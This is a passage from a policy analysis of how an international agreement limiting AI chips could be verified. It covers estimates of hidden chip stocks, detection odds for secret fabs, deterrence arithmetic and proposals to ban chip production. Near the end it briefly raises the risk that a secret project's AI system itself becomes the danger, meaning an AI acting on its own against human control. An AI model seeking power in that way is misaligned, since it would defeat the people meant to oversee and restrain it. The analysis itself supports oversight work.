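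The AI Futures Project's more specific estimate assumes that China runs its effort competently and that the US carries out the plan competently. The range is an 80 percent interval for what China could hold when the deal starts "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", so the US could still have strong suspicions.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range would be roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. At today's total of about 20 million, the same percentages would give 20,000 to 280,000. In the part where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000.

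The headline range combines existing and newly made chips, but the timing suggests that nearly all of them would come from existing stocks or from fabs already operating. A fab that China started only a year before the deal would probably still be under construction when the deal began, unless China had quickly converted an existing factory. Even if the small hidden plant ran for the whole year, its 130,000 H100-equivalents would be less than a tenth of the project's median estimate of about 1.5 million before allowing for detection. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging how much a secret fab could add after the deal.

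Epoch AI's estimate has the best evidence because it starts from particular cases. The chips in the alleged cases alone have about a quarter as much computing power as the chips China bought legally or made itself. But most of the allegations are unproven, and because the estimate concerns smuggling under export controls, it can't show how much inspectors at fabs would catch.

### Objections and replies

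The simplest objection is that a state could hide chips before the deal begins. According to ChinaTalk, it is still an open question how much computing power China has. Without a reliable total to check against, other governments might not notice if China left many chips out of its declaration.

MIRI accepts that some chips will stay hidden but expects their number to fall as they break. It knows of no good estimates of how quickly this happens. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* suggested that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If a fifth of the remaining hidden chips broke each year, a stock of 500,000 would shrink to about 164,000 in five years.

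This reply works only if the state can't make replacements. With a secret fab, the stock would settle at the level where production equals breakage:

steady stock = chips made each year ÷ share that breaks each year

For the small hidden plant, this is 130,000 ÷ 0.2, or 650,000 H100-equivalents. Even if nearly all the hidden chips on the first day were old, production monitoring would determine whether the hidden stock shrank or became permanent.

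Critics also point out that a state can prepare for a deal. The AI Futures Project's estimate assumes one year of preparation, but negotiations could easily take longer, and a government might anticipate them. With three years' notice, a state could build a fab, fill it with unregistered machines and hide some high-bandwidth memory. Baker suggests building a limited verification system early, with legal powers that governments can expand when they have the political will. He notes that the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. An early start would help track machines sold from then on, but it wouldn't help find those that China already has.

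Another objection is that states would have good reasons to cheat. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion argued that, in simple two-player models, the United States and China can each gain power by building a more capable AI than the agreement allows. Lowering the limit doesn't remove this incentive. Another participant replied that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when cheating would benefit them.

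MIRI relies more on fear, in an approach it calls "verification at gunpoint". It thinks leaders who believed that superintelligence could kill everyone would accept invasive inspections and would threaten sanctions or even attacks on AI facilities.

The strength of such a threat depends on the chance of detection. If p is the chance that others catch a cheating state, cheating pays on average only when:

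gain if undetected ÷ loss if caught > p ÷ (1 − p)

If three independent layers each catch half of violations, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain from succeeding is more than seven times the loss from being caught. If there is a 20 percent chance that all three layers fail together, a gain just over three times the loss is enough. Both figures assume that detection leads to punishment. A state that expected years of argument over the evidence would see much less risk in cheating.

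The AI Futures Project also replies that a secret project would progress slowly because it would have so little computing power compared with the permitted ones. This argument is convincing for the AI Futures Project's own plan, which lets the world's supply of chips grow enormously, but it would be much less convincing under a treaty that stopped that growth.

### Three levels of access

A monitor's chances of catching violations depend as much on its access as on the number of methods it uses. Under export controls, a monitor can use suppliers' records, satellites and informants. A deal without inspectors would add declarations of fabs and chips, and perhaps a duty not to interfere with satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union checked some of their early missile agreements with satellites, and presumably spies, but no inspections, although missile silos are much easier to count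 from above than boxes of dies.

The ratings in the table are judgements about a violation that yields about 130,000 H100-equivalents a year. "Good" means the monitor would probably find it within a year, and "poor" means it probably wouldn't.

| Route | Export controls alone | Deal without inspectors | Deal with inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reported output at a known fab | Poor; there is no declaration to check | Poor; suppliers' records can limit the number of wafers but not the yield | Good, if inspectors count and destroy failed dies |
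| Unreported machines at a known fab | Fair for imported machines, poor for domestic ones | Fair, if toolmakers report every sale honestly | Good |
| A secret fab | Poor in China, good in a country with no chip industry | Slightly better, because any unlisted fab is a violation | Fair in China, good in a country with no chip industry |
| An order under a false name | Good for large AI dies at foundries that follow US rules, poor for other chips | Good, if foundries report every buyer | Good, if buyers must account for the dies |

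Some of the ratings for export controls are based on real cases, such as the Shenzhen fabs, the toolmakers' sales to China and the TSMC dies that reached Huawei. The "good" rating for large AI dies is less certain because it is based on the design of the 2025 foundry rule, and there is no public case of the rule stopping a front company.

The ratings for a deal rest much more on opinion. Arithmetic supports the claim that inspectors could catch a falsely reported yield, because missing dies leave a gap in the count, but no one has published a trial at a working fab. The claim that inspectors would have only a fair chance of finding a secret fab in China has even less support, because it depends on guesses about how many factories look alike, how often employees talk and how soon Chinese toolmakers can equip a plant. Nuclear inspections are the best available comparison, but uranium is easier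 to detect than silicon.

A deal without inspectors would improve detection less than one might expect from its legal changes. China's toolmakers would have to report their sales, but outsiders couldn't check the reports without visiting the factories. Inspectors would help most at known fabs. In the search for secret fabs, they would mainly check suspicious buildings that others had already identified.

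### Stopping production altogether

Some of these problems would disappear if an agreement banned AI chip production, because inspectors would no longer have to work out whether a fab had made 485,100 good dies or 504,000. Any new AI chip would prove a violation, whatever its serial number or buyer.

One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion proposed going much further. The United States, China and their allies would destroy many existing AI chips, the fabs, the most advanced EUV machines and the equipment that makes those machines. They would also break up the engineering teams. The participant guessed that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to repair the agreement if it collapsed.

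How much a ban would help the monitor depends on what it covers:

| What the agreement bans | What becomes easier | What stays hard |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips only | Any new AI chip is evidence, and so is new high-bandwidth memory | The same fabs still make phone chips, so inspectors must check what is on the wafers |
| All chips made on advanced processes | Inspectors can seal or remove advanced machines and look for banned features on a wafer | A fab for older chips looks the same from above and can use many of the same machines |
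| All chipmaking | Immersion scanners and their photoresist have no lawful buyer; any working fab is a violation | Someone must account for every existing machine; display and solar-cell factories still look similar |

The broadest ban, on all chipmaking, would also make informants more likely, because every employee of a secret plant would know that the work was illegal. Under a deal that allowed some production, many might assume it was lawful. The participant who proposed dismantling the industry guessed that espionage would have a more than 70 percent chance of uncovering a secret project. That estimate is for the whole project rather than for a fab.

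Dismantling the fabs would create a new opportunity to cheat. Thousands of machines would leave their buildings at about the same time, and a state would need to hold back only one or two immersion scanners, along with the smaller tools, to equip the hidden plant. Inspectors could watch the machines being destroyed, as Baker suggests, but they would first need a complete list of them. No such list exists for China, so a ban would still require the same inventory work as monitoring the industry.

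A ban would also make each missed chip more important. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips might then gain a real strategic advantage. A rough calculation supports the second point. If a ban on new chips left the world's 20 million H100-equivalents running, and a fifth of the remaining chips broke each year, about 2.1 million would be left after ten years. The small hidden plant would by then have a working stock of about 580,000, more than a quarter of the legal supply. In a world with 200 million H100-equivalents, the same stock would be about 0.3 percent of the total.

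The participant who made the proposal answered that a secret project would struggle to gain power from its AI without a large legal supply of chips and robots to seize. If the project tried to build its own, the participant argued, others would notice and could bomb it. That may be right for a project that needs factories and armies, but it is less reassuring if the danger comes from the AI system itself.

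The economic cost would be enormous. The proposal's author expected little effect outside the AI industry and guessed the loss would be at most about twice as large as the stock market crash under Plan A. After another participant objected that a long delay to growth would cost far more than a short one, the author raised the estimate to between two and about three times. Even that seems too low, because the most advanced fabs also make the processors in phones and computers.

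Banning only new high-bandwidth memory would be cheaper and bring some of the same benefit. AI chips use nearly all of this memory, so phone makers could carry on much as before. Inspectors could concentrate on the few memory makers able to stack the dies. However, a state could still use stockpiled memory or accept slower AI chips with ordinary memory.
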